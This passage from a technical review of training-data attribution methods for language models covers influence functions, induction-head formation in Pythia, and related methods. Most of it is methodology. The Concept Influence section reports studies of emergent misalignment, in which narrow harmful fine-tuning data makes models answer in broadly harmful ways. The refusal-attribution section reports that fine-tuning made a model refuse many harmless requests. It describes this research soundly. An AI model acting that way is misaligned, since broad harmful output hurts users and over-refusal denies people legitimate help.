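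The derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of its loss, but a model whose induction heads are still forming is far from one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the Hessian may then have directions with zero or negative curvature. The Hessian has no inverse if any direction has zero curvature, and negative curvature can give a score the wrong sign. If the second weight in the earlier example had a curvature of −1 instead of 1, sample B's score would change from 1 to −1, even though training on B would still push the weight in the helpful direction.

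In practice, researchers use the Gauss–Newton matrix and add a positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but also changes the scores. With λ = 4, samples A, B and C score 0.25, 0.20 and −0.05, so A ranks first again and C again looks harmful, much as if there were no curvature term. A ranking that changes sharply with λ is a poor basis for choosing samples, so it is worth computing the ranking at several values of λ.

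Damping resembles stopping training early. Suppose the two weights train by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, and a sample keeps its extra weight at every step. The change in the probe, per unit of extra weight, then depends on how long training continues:

| Training steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
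| No limit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

After one step, the ranking is the same as without curvature. The influence function, which assumes the model has had time to settle, gives the ranking in the last row. In a formation window of several hundred steps, some directions may have settled while others have barely moved, so the best ranking for that window could lie between these two.

In early tests on neural networks, influence functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining without a given sample (Basu, Pope and Feizi, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, 2021). According to Bae and colleagues' summary of the results, accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the test example.

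Using handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed one training example at a time, retrained the network from scratch, and compared the results with influence estimates. Across five networks, the rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12, close to no relationship. They argue that influence functions instead estimate the effect of giving an example less weight while the network stays close to its current predictions and weights. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function, and its correlations with the influence estimates were between 0.52 and 0.99.

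The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports the argument that influence functions failed earlier tests because they were compared with the wrong target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the target proposed in that argument to large models.

This defends MDA only partially, because MDA is meant to explain a period in which the model changes quickly. Of the models Bae and colleagues tested, a two-layer transformer is the closest to those Chen and colleagues study, and in that model incomplete training was the largest source of disagreement with retraining. An MDA score is therefore best read as an estimate of which way a sample pushes the head at a given checkpoint. It does not measure whether that push still matters hundreds of steps later.

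### The path of training and the optimizer

The procedure scores all the samples at one set of weights, although the model trained on them at different steps. The formula also leaves out the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Trajectory-based methods try to include both the timing and the optimizer by following a sample's effect from the step at which the model trained on it to the end of training.

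Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such methods against a precise form of retraining. They left one sample out of a single update, repeated all the later updates on the same data, and measured the change in the final loss. With plain gradient descent, the estimate for weights θ_t, learning rate η and curvature H_t at step t is:

effect ≈ η ∇f(θ_final)ᵀ × [product of (I − ηH_t) over the later steps] × ∇L(z)

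Here f is the final loss, I is the identity matrix and ∇L(z) is the gradient at the step that used z. Each later update shrinks the sample's effect in directions of positive curvature. In the two-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, ten more steps would leave 0.6 percent of the push on the first weight and 35 percent of the push on the second.

Most language models train with AdamW, however. This optimizer keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Leaving out a sample changes both averages, and so affects the size of later updates as well as the current one. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes these effects and compared it with the older one, which assumes plain gradient descent. The numbers are rank correlations with the true effect of leaving out a sample:

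| Model and training | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain gradient descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |

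Matching the formula to the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in the language models. The formulas were less accurate at higher learning rates because they approximate each update by a straight line, which works less well for larger updates. Accuracy also fell with the number of later training steps, as errors accumulated. In the image networks, the AdamW formula almost perfectly ranked the samples within a batch used near the end of training.

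MDA uses a different formula and a different outcome, so these figures don't measure its accuracy, but they give some reason to doubt it. Both language models were already pretrained, and neither test covered the first few thousand steps, when the weights change fastest. If the optimizer and the learning rate matter this much in a trained model, they probably matter at least as much while a head is forming.

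### Effects through other heads

A score restricted to one head's weights misses any effect a sample has by changing other parts of the model. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so a sample that improves only the previous-token head could make the induction head work better, but the score would not count this improvement.

In the two-weight example, suppose the first weight belongs to the induction head and the second to the previous-token head. A score that covers only the first weight would be 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. B, the most helpful of the three overall, would appear to have no effect, and C would appear harmful.

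Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and chose it deliberately. They argue that adding up influence along every path would introduce a lot of noise and make it hard to tell which head a sample had affected. They recover some of the missing information by scoring the previous-token head separately. This gives a second list of samples, but it can't show how much each one helps the induction head.

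They also checked whether the scores were specific to induction. They took the 100,000 top-ranked samples for the 14M model's main induction head and scored them again for every other head. The scores were roughly ten times higher for induction heads than for most others. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't just pick out text with large gradients everywhere. The comparison doesn't test the omitted paths, because all its scores exclude them.

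### Tests with known sources

Another way to test influence scores is to check whether they pick out data that researchers know a model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without particular kinds of sentences in the training set. They took test questions that only the model with the full data got right, and examined the ten training sentences with the highest scores for each question. To focus on the grammar being tested, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect version of it.

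The share of the top ten samples that came from the removed data varied widely. It was at most 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars", where the wrong version has "all" instead of "few", and at most 35 percent for facts. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was at most 30 percent, while a keyword search reached 100 percent. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods tested and the best on all four grammar patterns.

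Top-ranked sentences from outside the removed data were often still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match a pronoun to "boy". An unexpected sample near the top of an MDA ranking could likewise be a real but indirect source, or it could be an error, and reading the sample isn't enough to tell which.

Repetition in the training data also makes the right documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70 percent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, its top 50 included only 45 percent of the right ones. Data that teaches copying is much more redundant than this, since most ordinary text repeats itself.

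Yu and colleagues traced many of the failures to averaging over a whole document, since the useful evidence was usually in a few tokens and the rest added noise. The ordinary loss made this worse. Its gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token, so a token that the model already predicts confidently contributes almost nothing. They removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these two changes, a simple gradient comparison found 100 percent of the correct documents in one test, up from 1 percent.

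Both problems could affect MDA. Pythia's training samples are 2,048 tokens long, so averaging over a sample could hide a short stretch of useful repetition. The factor 1 − p should distort the scores little at the start of the formation window, when the model still copies badly. As copying improves, repeated tokens become easier to predict, and the scores may begin to understate the influence of the text that teaches copying best. Scoring tokens separately would show whether this happens.

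*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes several recent studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. Matlin and colleagues describe one case that used EK-FAC on a model the same size as the largest Pythia model in the MDA experiments. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores for toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Some of those documents ranked highly because of common function words or a few unusual tokens in otherwise harmless text.

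Chen and colleagues' retraining experiments change at least 10,000 samples at a time, so they can't show whether any one sample's score is right. Researchers could test this directly by borrowing Deng and colleagues' design. They would pick samples from across the ranking, leave each out of the one update that used it, repeat the rest of the formation window in the same order, and compare the change in the probe with the sample's score. One sample is only 1/1,024 of a Pythia batch, so the changes would be tiny, and everything else that could vary between runs would have to stay fixed.

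## Other ways to link data to internal structure

MDA starts from a head that researchers have already chosen, and its curvature approximation is least reliable early in training. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses a method that covers all of a model's heads at once and needs no inverse Hessian. The method estimates susceptibilities, which describe how a head's measured structure responds when the training data shifts slightly toward one token in its context.

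### From sampled weights to susceptibilities

For one head, the calculation has four steps:

1. *Sample nearby weights.* Freeze every weight outside the head, and move the head's own weights by gradient descent with random noise added. A pull toward the trained values keeps the samples close to them. Wang and Murfet ran this process four times and took 300 samples from each run.
2. *Measure the head's slack.* For each sample, record how far the model's average loss has risen above its value at the trained weights. If it rises only a little, the head's weights have room to vary.
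3. *Measure the loss on each token.* For the same samples, record the loss on every token of interest, minus the average loss.
4. *Compare the two.* Compute their covariance, which is positive when they rise and fall together, and reverse its sign.

susceptibility = −Cov(rise in average loss, loss on the token − average loss)

Suppose there are three samples of a head's weights and two tokens, P and Q:

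| Sample | Rise in average loss | Loss on P, relative to average | Loss on Q, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The covariance is about 0.013 for P and −0.013 for Q, so the susceptibilities are −0.013 and 0.013. The signs flip because weights with a high loss are sampled less often. Extra training weight on P would therefore make sample 3 rarer. Sample 3 also has the largest rise in average loss, so the average rise would fall and the head would have more slack. Extra training weight on Q would have the opposite effect.

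A susceptibility estimates the change in how tightly the data constrains a head's weights, not the change in a stated skill, as an MDA score does. It therefore doesn't measure how much a token helps the head to copy, and any link to copying has to be inferred from which heads and tokens have unusual values.

### Pairing heads with patterns in the data

The susceptibilities form a matrix, χ, with one row per head and one column per token. Wang and Murfet factor it with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

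χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each component, u contains one number per head and v contains one number per token. Shifting the data along v changes the heads along u, and σ is the strength of that response.

In the original model, which has 16 heads, the first component accounts for about 96 percent of the variance and the second, which concerns induction, for only 2.2 percent. Once each head's values are rescaled to a common spread, the second component separates the induction heads and the earlier heads that supply them from all the others, across random seeds. Tokens that complete a repeated pair have strongly negative values. For example, in an abstract about an enzyme, the most negative tokens were in rare biological terms, and only from each term's second appearance onward.

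The match isn't exact, because the second component contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model and also contrasts repeated pairs with word endings. A change along this component could therefore affect more than copying.

The same matrix can then run in reverse. If dh is a small change in the weights on the tokens and dμ is the resulting change in the heads, then dμ = χ dh. To produce a desired change, solve for the data:

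dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest reweighting that achieves the desired change or, if none does, comes closest to it. If the desired change is u₂, the reweighting is v₂/σ₂, which weights each token in proportion to its value in the second component.

A weak component takes a large reweighting. Suppose a model has two heads and two kinds of text, with these susceptibilities:

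| | Text type 1 | Text type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Head 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Adding 0.1 to the weight of both types of text raises both heads' values by 1. To raise head 1's value by 1 and lower head 2's by 1, we have to add 1 to the weight of the first type and subtract 1 from the weight of the second. This change is ten times as large because the two types affect the heads almost alike. The formula is exact only for tiny changes, so needing a large one is a problem for a component as small as the induction one. Wang and Murfet suspect that the straight-line approximation was too inaccurate in a second experiment, on matching brackets. For induction, they took only the direction of the change from the formula and chose its size themselves.

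### Reweighting the induction circuit

The experiment used an attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities on the trained model for about 4,000 steps' worth of text. They then trained new models on that text for about 20,000 steps, repeating it several times.

Each token's loss was weighted according to the token's second-component value. Tokens below −2, the clearest cases of repetition, had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between had an intermediate weight. For example, a token at −1 had a weight of 0.5 in the 0 setting and 2.5 in the 4 setting. Each setting had four models, trained with different seeds.

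At weight 0, induction heads were almost entirely absent. At weights 2 and 4, they formed sooner than in the unweighted models and reached higher prefix-matching scores, and previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Unweighted models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models at weight 4 often had three.

Besides the changes to induction, susceptibilities at weight 0 shifted somewhat for parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original, unweighted data, the unweighted model had the lowest loss and the weight-0 model the highest. So the models at weights 2 and 4 had stronger induction heads but predicted ordinary text slightly worse. Their losses mostly began to differ from the unweighted model's at about the step where induction heads normally form, although the weight-4 model's diverged earlier.

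Wang and Murfet compared these runs only with unweighted training, not with a control that applied the same weights to randomly chosen tokens. The missing control probably matters little for the weight-0 result, since the induction score still rose when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95 percent of samples, though in a different model. The control matters more for the earlier formation at weights 2 and 4, because batch size alone can change when induction heads form.

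It is also unclear how much the susceptibilities added. Wang and Murfet's experiment is good evidence that the second component picks out text that matters for induction heads. But Şahin and colleagues weakened induction heads with a simple rule for finding repeated token pairs, and such a rule might have found much the same text with almost no computing. Wang and Murfet's calculation took about 7.7 billion forward passes, some 500 times as much computing as training the model. They expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the computing needed for training grows faster with model size than the computing needed to measure susceptibilities at one checkpoint.

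### Influence that changes during training

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) take a similar covariance at many checkpoints to show when the data mattered, which susceptibilities from a finished model can't do. They sample weights around each checkpoint and measure how the losses on two tokens or training examples, i and j, vary together. If the covariance is positive, giving i more weight in training should lower the loss on j. The Bayesian influence function is this covariance with a minus sign in front, so a negative value in the paper's plots means that i helps. It is defined at any checkpoint, including those in a formation window, where the ordinary influence function has no sound derivation.

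Their argument for why influence should change begins with a model in transition between two states, such as before and after it learns to copy. Let p be the probability that a sampled set of weights belongs to the first state. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov(i, j) = average covariance within each state + p(1 − p) × (change in i's average loss) × (change in j's average loss)

The second part is zero when all the samples belong to one state and largest when p is one half. If i and j are both repeated tokens whose loss falls from 6 nats to 2 when the model learns to copy, the second part is 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4 when p is one half, and 0.76 when 95 percent of the samples are in one state. The influence of repeated text on other repeated text should therefore peak during the transition.

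Influence can also change sign. Copying makes predictions worse for some tokens, like the word after "Mrs" in the *Harry Potter* passage. Suppose it raises such a token's loss from 1 nat to 2. The second part of the token's covariance with i is then 0.25 × 4 × (−1) = −1 at the midpoint. If the covariance within each state is 0.3, the total goes from 0.3 to −0.7 and back to 0.3. Extra weight on i would therefore help that token before and after the transition but hurt it in the middle.

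This derivation treats training as sampling from a probability distribution over weights, but a real run follows a single path. Lee and colleagues regard this gap as the main weakness in the theory, so they tested the prediction by retraining a small linear network that learns the properties of living things. The network learns to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" while it was learning what an animal is, but hurt once it had to separate mammals from birds. They also left "dog" out for 100 passes through the data at various points in training. This hurt the learning of "cat" most around pass 3,000 and helped it most around pass 6,000, near the extremes of the measured influence.

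The language-model evidence is less direct. In the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, the influence of repeated-pair tokens on one another began to grow around step 128, strengthened for about 30,000 steps and then declined. The influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign early in training. To follow induction-head formation more closely, Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. On sequences of random tokens repeated once, influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and leveled off, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The heads' induction scores started to rise just before the influence did, so the rise in influence reflected the transition but came too late to predict it.

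They also tested timing directly in a 3-million-parameter language model. Tokens that completed a repeated pair received four times the usual weight for 500 steps, starting at a different step in each run:

| Extra weight during steps | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Later formation, or no stable heads |
| 2,000–2,500 | Formation much as usual, with the score staying high for longer |
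| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Rapid rise during the window |

The heads formed around step 7,000 without extra weight and as early as step 5,000 with it. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order, which removes two sources of chance. But each window had only one run, and no run put extra weight on random tokens for comparison, so the finding that early weighting does harm, in particular, needs replication.

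This harm may be compatible with Wang and Murfet's finding that models formed induction heads sooner when repeated tokens had four times the weight from the first step. Their extra weight stayed in place throughout training, including the later steps in which Lee and colleagues found that it helps, and this later benefit could have outweighed any early damage.

### Evenly spread influence in the formation window

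Chen and colleagues seem to have found no peak. They divided the 14M model's formation window into 100-step intervals, and high-influence samples were about equally common in each. Positive influence also exceeded negative influence by a steady margin. They conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation and that no special batch of data sets off the rise.

They supported this with a replacement test. They replaced the high-influence samples in steps 1,400–1,500 with high-influence samples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. Samples from all three periods worked better than random replacements, by more than three standard errors.

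These results are compatible with stagewise influence because the two concern different kinds of timing. MDA scores every sample at one set of weights, and Pythia's data is shuffled, so each stretch of 100 steps contains a similar mixture of text and should receive similar scores. An even spread shows that useful text arrives at a constant rate, but not whether the model responds to that text equally at every step, which is what Lee and colleagues measured.

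The replacement test has the same limit. It moved samples from different periods into a single period, so it shows that the samples are interchangeable. To test whether the model's response to the same samples changes during training, one could insert a fixed list of samples into otherwise identical runs at, say, steps 300, 900 and 1,500. Calculating MDA scores separately at several checkpoints would take less compute and could be done first. If the ranking or the size of the scores changed a lot between steps 1,000 and 2,000, steady accumulation would be an incomplete account. The timed experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the account is incomplete, at least for their smaller model.

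Both findings could be true if suitable text is always available but the model can use it only after other parts, perhaps the previous-token head, have formed. For speeding up a head, the point in training when samples are inserted would then matter more than the point they came from.

### Features and behaviors instead of heads

Many model behaviors have not been traced to any attention head. Researchers often look instead for features, which are directions in a layer's activation vector that correspond to something recognizable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds these directions automatically. It is trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time.

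Chen and colleagues suggest applying MDA to a feature by using its activation, or how well the autoencoder reconstructs it, as the probe. They tried this on two features of Pythia-70M. The top-ranked samples for one contained mathematical notation in LaTeX, and those for the other had many line breaks. They inspected these samples but did no retraining, so the lists show a resemblance but don't yet show that the samples contributed to the features.

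They propose using a feature's autoencoder weights, which are not part of the language model. The model's training loss depends on these weights only if the autoencoder's rebuilt activations replace the real ones, and changing the weights alters the autoencoder rather than the model. A score based on them is therefore hard to interpret as an account of how pretraining produced the feature. Retraining would also create a matching problem, because a new model needs a new autoencoder, whose feature 9,500 may be unrelated to the old one.

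Concept Influence avoids the first problem by keeping the model's own weights. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fix a direction v in one layer and use the activation along v as the outcome in an influence function, in place of the loss on a test answer. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to the activations. They also show that dropping the curvature and several other terms leads to two much cheaper scores:

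| Method | Score for a training example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss for a test answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the activation along v | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Activation along v for the training answer, minus that for the model's own answer | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activation along v for the training answer | 57 |

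The times for the first two methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian. The Vector Filter ranks examples by how strongly they activate the feature, without estimating any effect of training. Influence functions were meant to improve on this kind of similarity search.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four by fine-tuning two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their test case was emergent misalignment, in which training on material that is bad in one narrow way, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Half of each dataset was bad and half was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were.

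Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the rating considerably. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model worse than training on everything. With insecure code, the rating was near 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected part. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The two scores that need less compute were competitive when the training material resembled the test questions, but unreliable when it didn't. On school mathematics problems with incorrect solutions, the Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

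The order was different on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. The Vector Filter gave the best result. Training on only the 5 percent of conversations it ranked safest produced the same score of 67 with an evil rating of 0.8. Part of that improvement may come from training on less data, because the rating rose with the amount of data.

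Removing the highest-ranked training examples may have little effect on a concept that depends on a lot of data. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) removed the 10,000 images that an attribution method ranked highest for a concept and retrained the network. The concept still appeared in the same place in the network, and they suggest that it comes from many examples that each contribute a little. They did not test whether the network learned the concept more slowly without those images.

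### Attribution to a model of the model

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, go a step further from the individual component. Their target is a formula that predicts when a model will refuse a request. They took 75 sparse-autoencoder features from one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients:

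W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds the features' activations on a set of prompts, Y holds the log-probability that the reply begins "I can't", and λ sets the penalty. Each coefficient in W measures a feature's association with refusal. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took one training step on that example alone, measured the changes in X and Y, and worked out how W would change.

This can show side effects of a single example. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog moved the coefficient of the feature for violent scenes toward refusal, as expected. It also moved the coefficients for describing religious and ethnic groups toward refusal, and the coefficient for copyright requests toward compliance.

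The formula is the weak point. It classified 69.6 percent of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, barely above the 68.0 percent from always giving the more common answer. On a balanced set of only harmful prompts, it beat that baseline by more, with 63.9 percent against 50 percent. Attribution to W therefore traces data only to this rough approximation, and it misses examples that change refusal in some other way.

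Habibi and colleagues then used the scores to drop fine-tuning examples whose main effect fell on the wrong features. They graded replies to 200 prompts:

| Model | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% |
| Automatic removal | 80.0% |
| Removal after human review | 84.0% |

Automatic removal produced one more correct reply out of 200 than full fine-tuning, and human review produced nine more. Fine-tuning made the model refuse far more harmful requests but also many harmless ones, which is why its overall accuracy fell. The comparison used only one seed and had no control that removed the same number of examples at random, and the fine-tuning sets differed in size and balance. Most of the gain came with human review, so the result supports using the scores to decide which examples to review, but provides little evidence about how well the scores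 work alone.

### Choosing a method

MDA is the most direct way to rank pretraining documents for a known head. It defines the outcome in terms of what the head does, and the compute it needs is manageable even for a model with billions of parameters.

Susceptibilities are more useful earlier, when nobody knows which heads work together or which tokens matter to them. Mapping one checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter model took about three times as much compute as training it, which is acceptable for exploration. Scoring enough text to reweight a whole training run is currently practical only for very small models. For questions about timing, the Bayesian influence function can be computed for the same tokens at a series of checkpoints, if the checkpoints are close together around the time the head forms.

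Concept Influence suits a behavior that has a clear direction in the activations but no known head. If the training examples look like the situations of concern, the Vector Filter is worth trying first, since it takes a twentieth of the time and can run before any fine-tuning. If the harmful examples may be disguised, the gradient-based version is safer. The symbolic method makes sense only when the fine-tuning set is small enough that people can read what it flags, and the fitted formula predicts the behavior much better than a constant guess.

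For induction heads, a short program that finds repeated token pairs is an alternative to all of these methods and uses less compute. Running it alongside the chosen method shows which samples only the chosen method found, and retraining on those samples would test whether they justify the extra compute.

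## Removing and adding the high-influence samples

If an influence ranking is right, a head should form later or more weakly without the top-ranked samples, and sooner with more of them. Researchers test this by changing the data and retraining. But any change to the data also changes something else about the run, such as its length or the number of samples per update, and that other change may be the cause of any difference in the head.

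### Ways to change the data

| Change | What happens to the chosen samples | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | They stay in the batch but add nothing to the gradient | Fewer samples shape each update |
| Deletion | They leave the training data | The run is shorter, and later samples move to earlier steps |
| Replacement | Other text takes their places | The new text has effects of its own |
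| Duplication | The model trains on them again | The run is longer, and the model may memorize them |
| Synthetic text | Generated text imitates their structure | The run is longer, and the wording is less varied |

Chen and colleagues removed samples by masking their loss, which preserves the number of steps and the order of the other samples. Masking a tenth of the samples leaves about 922 in a Pythia batch of 1,024. If the code still divides the total loss by 1,024, the gradient shrinks by about 10 percent. If it divides by 922, each remaining sample gets about 11 percent more weight. The choice probably matters little with AdamW, which cancels most of a uniform shrinkage in the gradient.

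Insertion has a larger side effect because it delays all the later training data. At 1,024 samples per step, 100,000 inserted samples add about 98 steps. If they go in at step 900, the batch that the original run used at step 1,600 arrives at about step 1,698. At the same step number, the altered run has therefore trained on less ordinary text than the original, and at the same place in the data it has had about 98 more updates. The learning rate usually depends on the step number, so the delayed batches are also usually trained at different learning rates than in the original run. Inserting the same number of random samples in another run produces the same shifts, so that run is a better comparison than the unaltered one.

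Researchers can also choose between changing whole samples and changing single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes two token-level methods. The first masks the loss on unwanted tokens but leaves them in the input, which keeps the context coherent, though the model may still learn something about them. The second also replaces the tokens with a marker, which hides them completely but leaves gaps in the text.

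For an induction head, it matters which tokens the loss mask covers. When a passage mentions the Dursleys twice, the loss on the second mention trains the model to copy the name. Masking the loss on the first mention would not remove this training signal, because the model could still read the name there and copy it later. Şahin and colleagues removed the signal for repeated token pairs by masking the loss on the second occurrence, which leaves the text unchanged.

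Token masking saves almost no compute. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) explains that the model must still process the whole sequence to predict the remaining tokens, and that standard software also runs the backward pass over all of it. Dropping a whole sequence avoids both the forward and backward passes for that sequence.

Any cutoff also misses some relevant text. In *DETER* (2026), a study of keeping medical knowledge out of a model, a document filter at its best-balanced threshold would have left 15 percent of the medical documents in the data. Even a few such documents can quickly lower a model's loss on the subject. Repetitive text is much more common than medical text, so removing the top tenth of a ranking is unlikely to remove all the text that teaches copying.

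### Retraining the Pythia models

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of removing and adding samples on the induction head and the previous-token head they had chosen in each of four models. In some runs they masked the top-ranked samples, and in others they inserted extra copies at a single point in training. The percentages below are shares of the samples scored.

| Head | Steps searched | Samples scored | Masked | Inserted | Insertion step |
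|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M induction | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (9.8%) | 900 |
| 31M induction | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) | 120,000 (9.8%) | 800 |
| 70M induction | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (9.8%) | 700 |
| 160M induction | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (12.2%) | 600 |
| 14M previous-token | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 100,000 (8.1%) | 100,000 (8.1%) | 500 |
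| 31M previous-token | 0–1,099 | 1,126,400 | 110,000 (9.8%) | 110,000 (9.8%) | 800 |
| 70M previous-token | 0–899 | 921,600 | 80,000 (8.7%) | 80,000 (8.7%) | 600 |
| 160M previous-token | 0–699 | 716,800 | 10,000 (1.4%) | 70,000 (9.8%) | 500 |

Masking the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the formation of both kinds of head in all four models. Masking the same number of random samples had a negligible effect. Inserting the top-ranked samples made the scores rise sooner than inserting random ones did. Masking removed the fewest samples for the previous-token head in the 160M model, only about 14 from each batch of 1,024.

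The heads' output changed along with their attention. Chen and colleagues removed the induction head from each altered run of the 14M model and measured how far the correct token's logit dropped. Ranking the runs by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by prefix-matching score. The samples chosen for that head also strengthened or weakened the model's other induction heads. That fits the sample rankings, in which three induction heads shared many top samples with one another and far fewer with three other heads.

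The heads reached similar final scores whether the top-ranked samples were masked or duplicated. The interventions therefore changed how fast the heads formed more than how they ended up, which limits the evidence they provide about a head's origins. The time of measurement also matters, because a comparison made only at the end of a long run would have shown little effect.

In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score dropped early in the runs with inserted samples. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign of faster formation. As evidence, they cite a longer unaltered run of the 14M model, where the score fluctuates after step 2,000. But that run shows only that the score of a fully formed head can vary. Another possible explanation is that about 100 consecutive steps of unusually repetitive text disturbed training. Chen and colleagues' tests of how to insert samples, described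 below, give this explanation some support.

The insertions also differed in whether the model had already seen the samples being copied. For the 14M induction head, the copies went in at step 900, before any of the originals, which came from steps 1,000 to 1,999. In the other three models, the search for induction-head samples began at step 0. High-influence samples were spread evenly through the steps searched, so each model had already trained on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them by the insertion point. The 14M run tests the effect of training on useful text early, while the others mostly test the effect of a second exposure. Acceleration in both cases makes the result more general, but the sizes of the effects aren't strictly comparable.

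### Share of influence and amount of data

In the 14M model, masking removed more than the top tenth of the positively scored samples, which accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. The head still formed, which shows that adding up influence scores doesn't predict the effect of removing many samples.

The earlier test with random masking suggests the same thing. Masking 95 percent of the samples left about 51 per step, or some 104,000 tokens, and the induction score kept rising. This also removed about 95 percent of the high-influence samples, nearly as many as targeted masking did. But high-influence samples still made up about a tenth of the text used for each update after random masking, whereas targeted masking left none.

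Chen and colleagues favor a steady-accumulation account, in which high-influence samples make a head form sooner because they carry more of the useful signal. If only the total amount of signal mattered, masking 95 percent of the data should make the head take about twenty times as long to form. The mix of samples in each update may matter more, partly because AdamW makes steps of similar size whether many or few samples contribute. Masking random samples until the total influence removed matches that of the targeted run could test this. If the mix matters more, random masking should cause a much smaller delay.

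Chen and colleagues swapped high-influence samples between stages of the 14M run, which kept the number of steps and samples the same. The swapped samples still worked better than random replacements, so neither a longer run nor a smaller batch can explain the difference.

### One block or spread out

Chen and colleagues compared ways of inserting samples in 25 runs of the 14M model, including one unaltered run. They inserted top-ranked natural samples, synthetic samples or random samples. Each insertion used 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples, either in one block after step 900 or spread evenly over steps 900 to 1,400. The smallest amount adds about 12 steps and the largest about 98. The largest amount, when spread out, is roughly 200 inserted samples for every original batch of 1,024.

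With natural samples, larger amounts worked better, and spreading them out always worked better than inserting them in one block. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of spreading to a gentler change in the training data, because a block of similar text pushes the weights hard in one direction and may interfere with other learning.

However, spreading the samples out also delivers them later. The 14M model's induction score starts to rise steeply at about step 1,200. A single block of 100,000 samples ends by about step 998, while the spread-out version continues into the rise. Lee and colleagues found that extra weight on repeated tokens did harm early in training and helped later, at least in their smaller model. The advantage of spreading the samples out could therefore come from better timing. A block inserted at about step 1,150, the middle of the interval, would help separate the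 two explanations.

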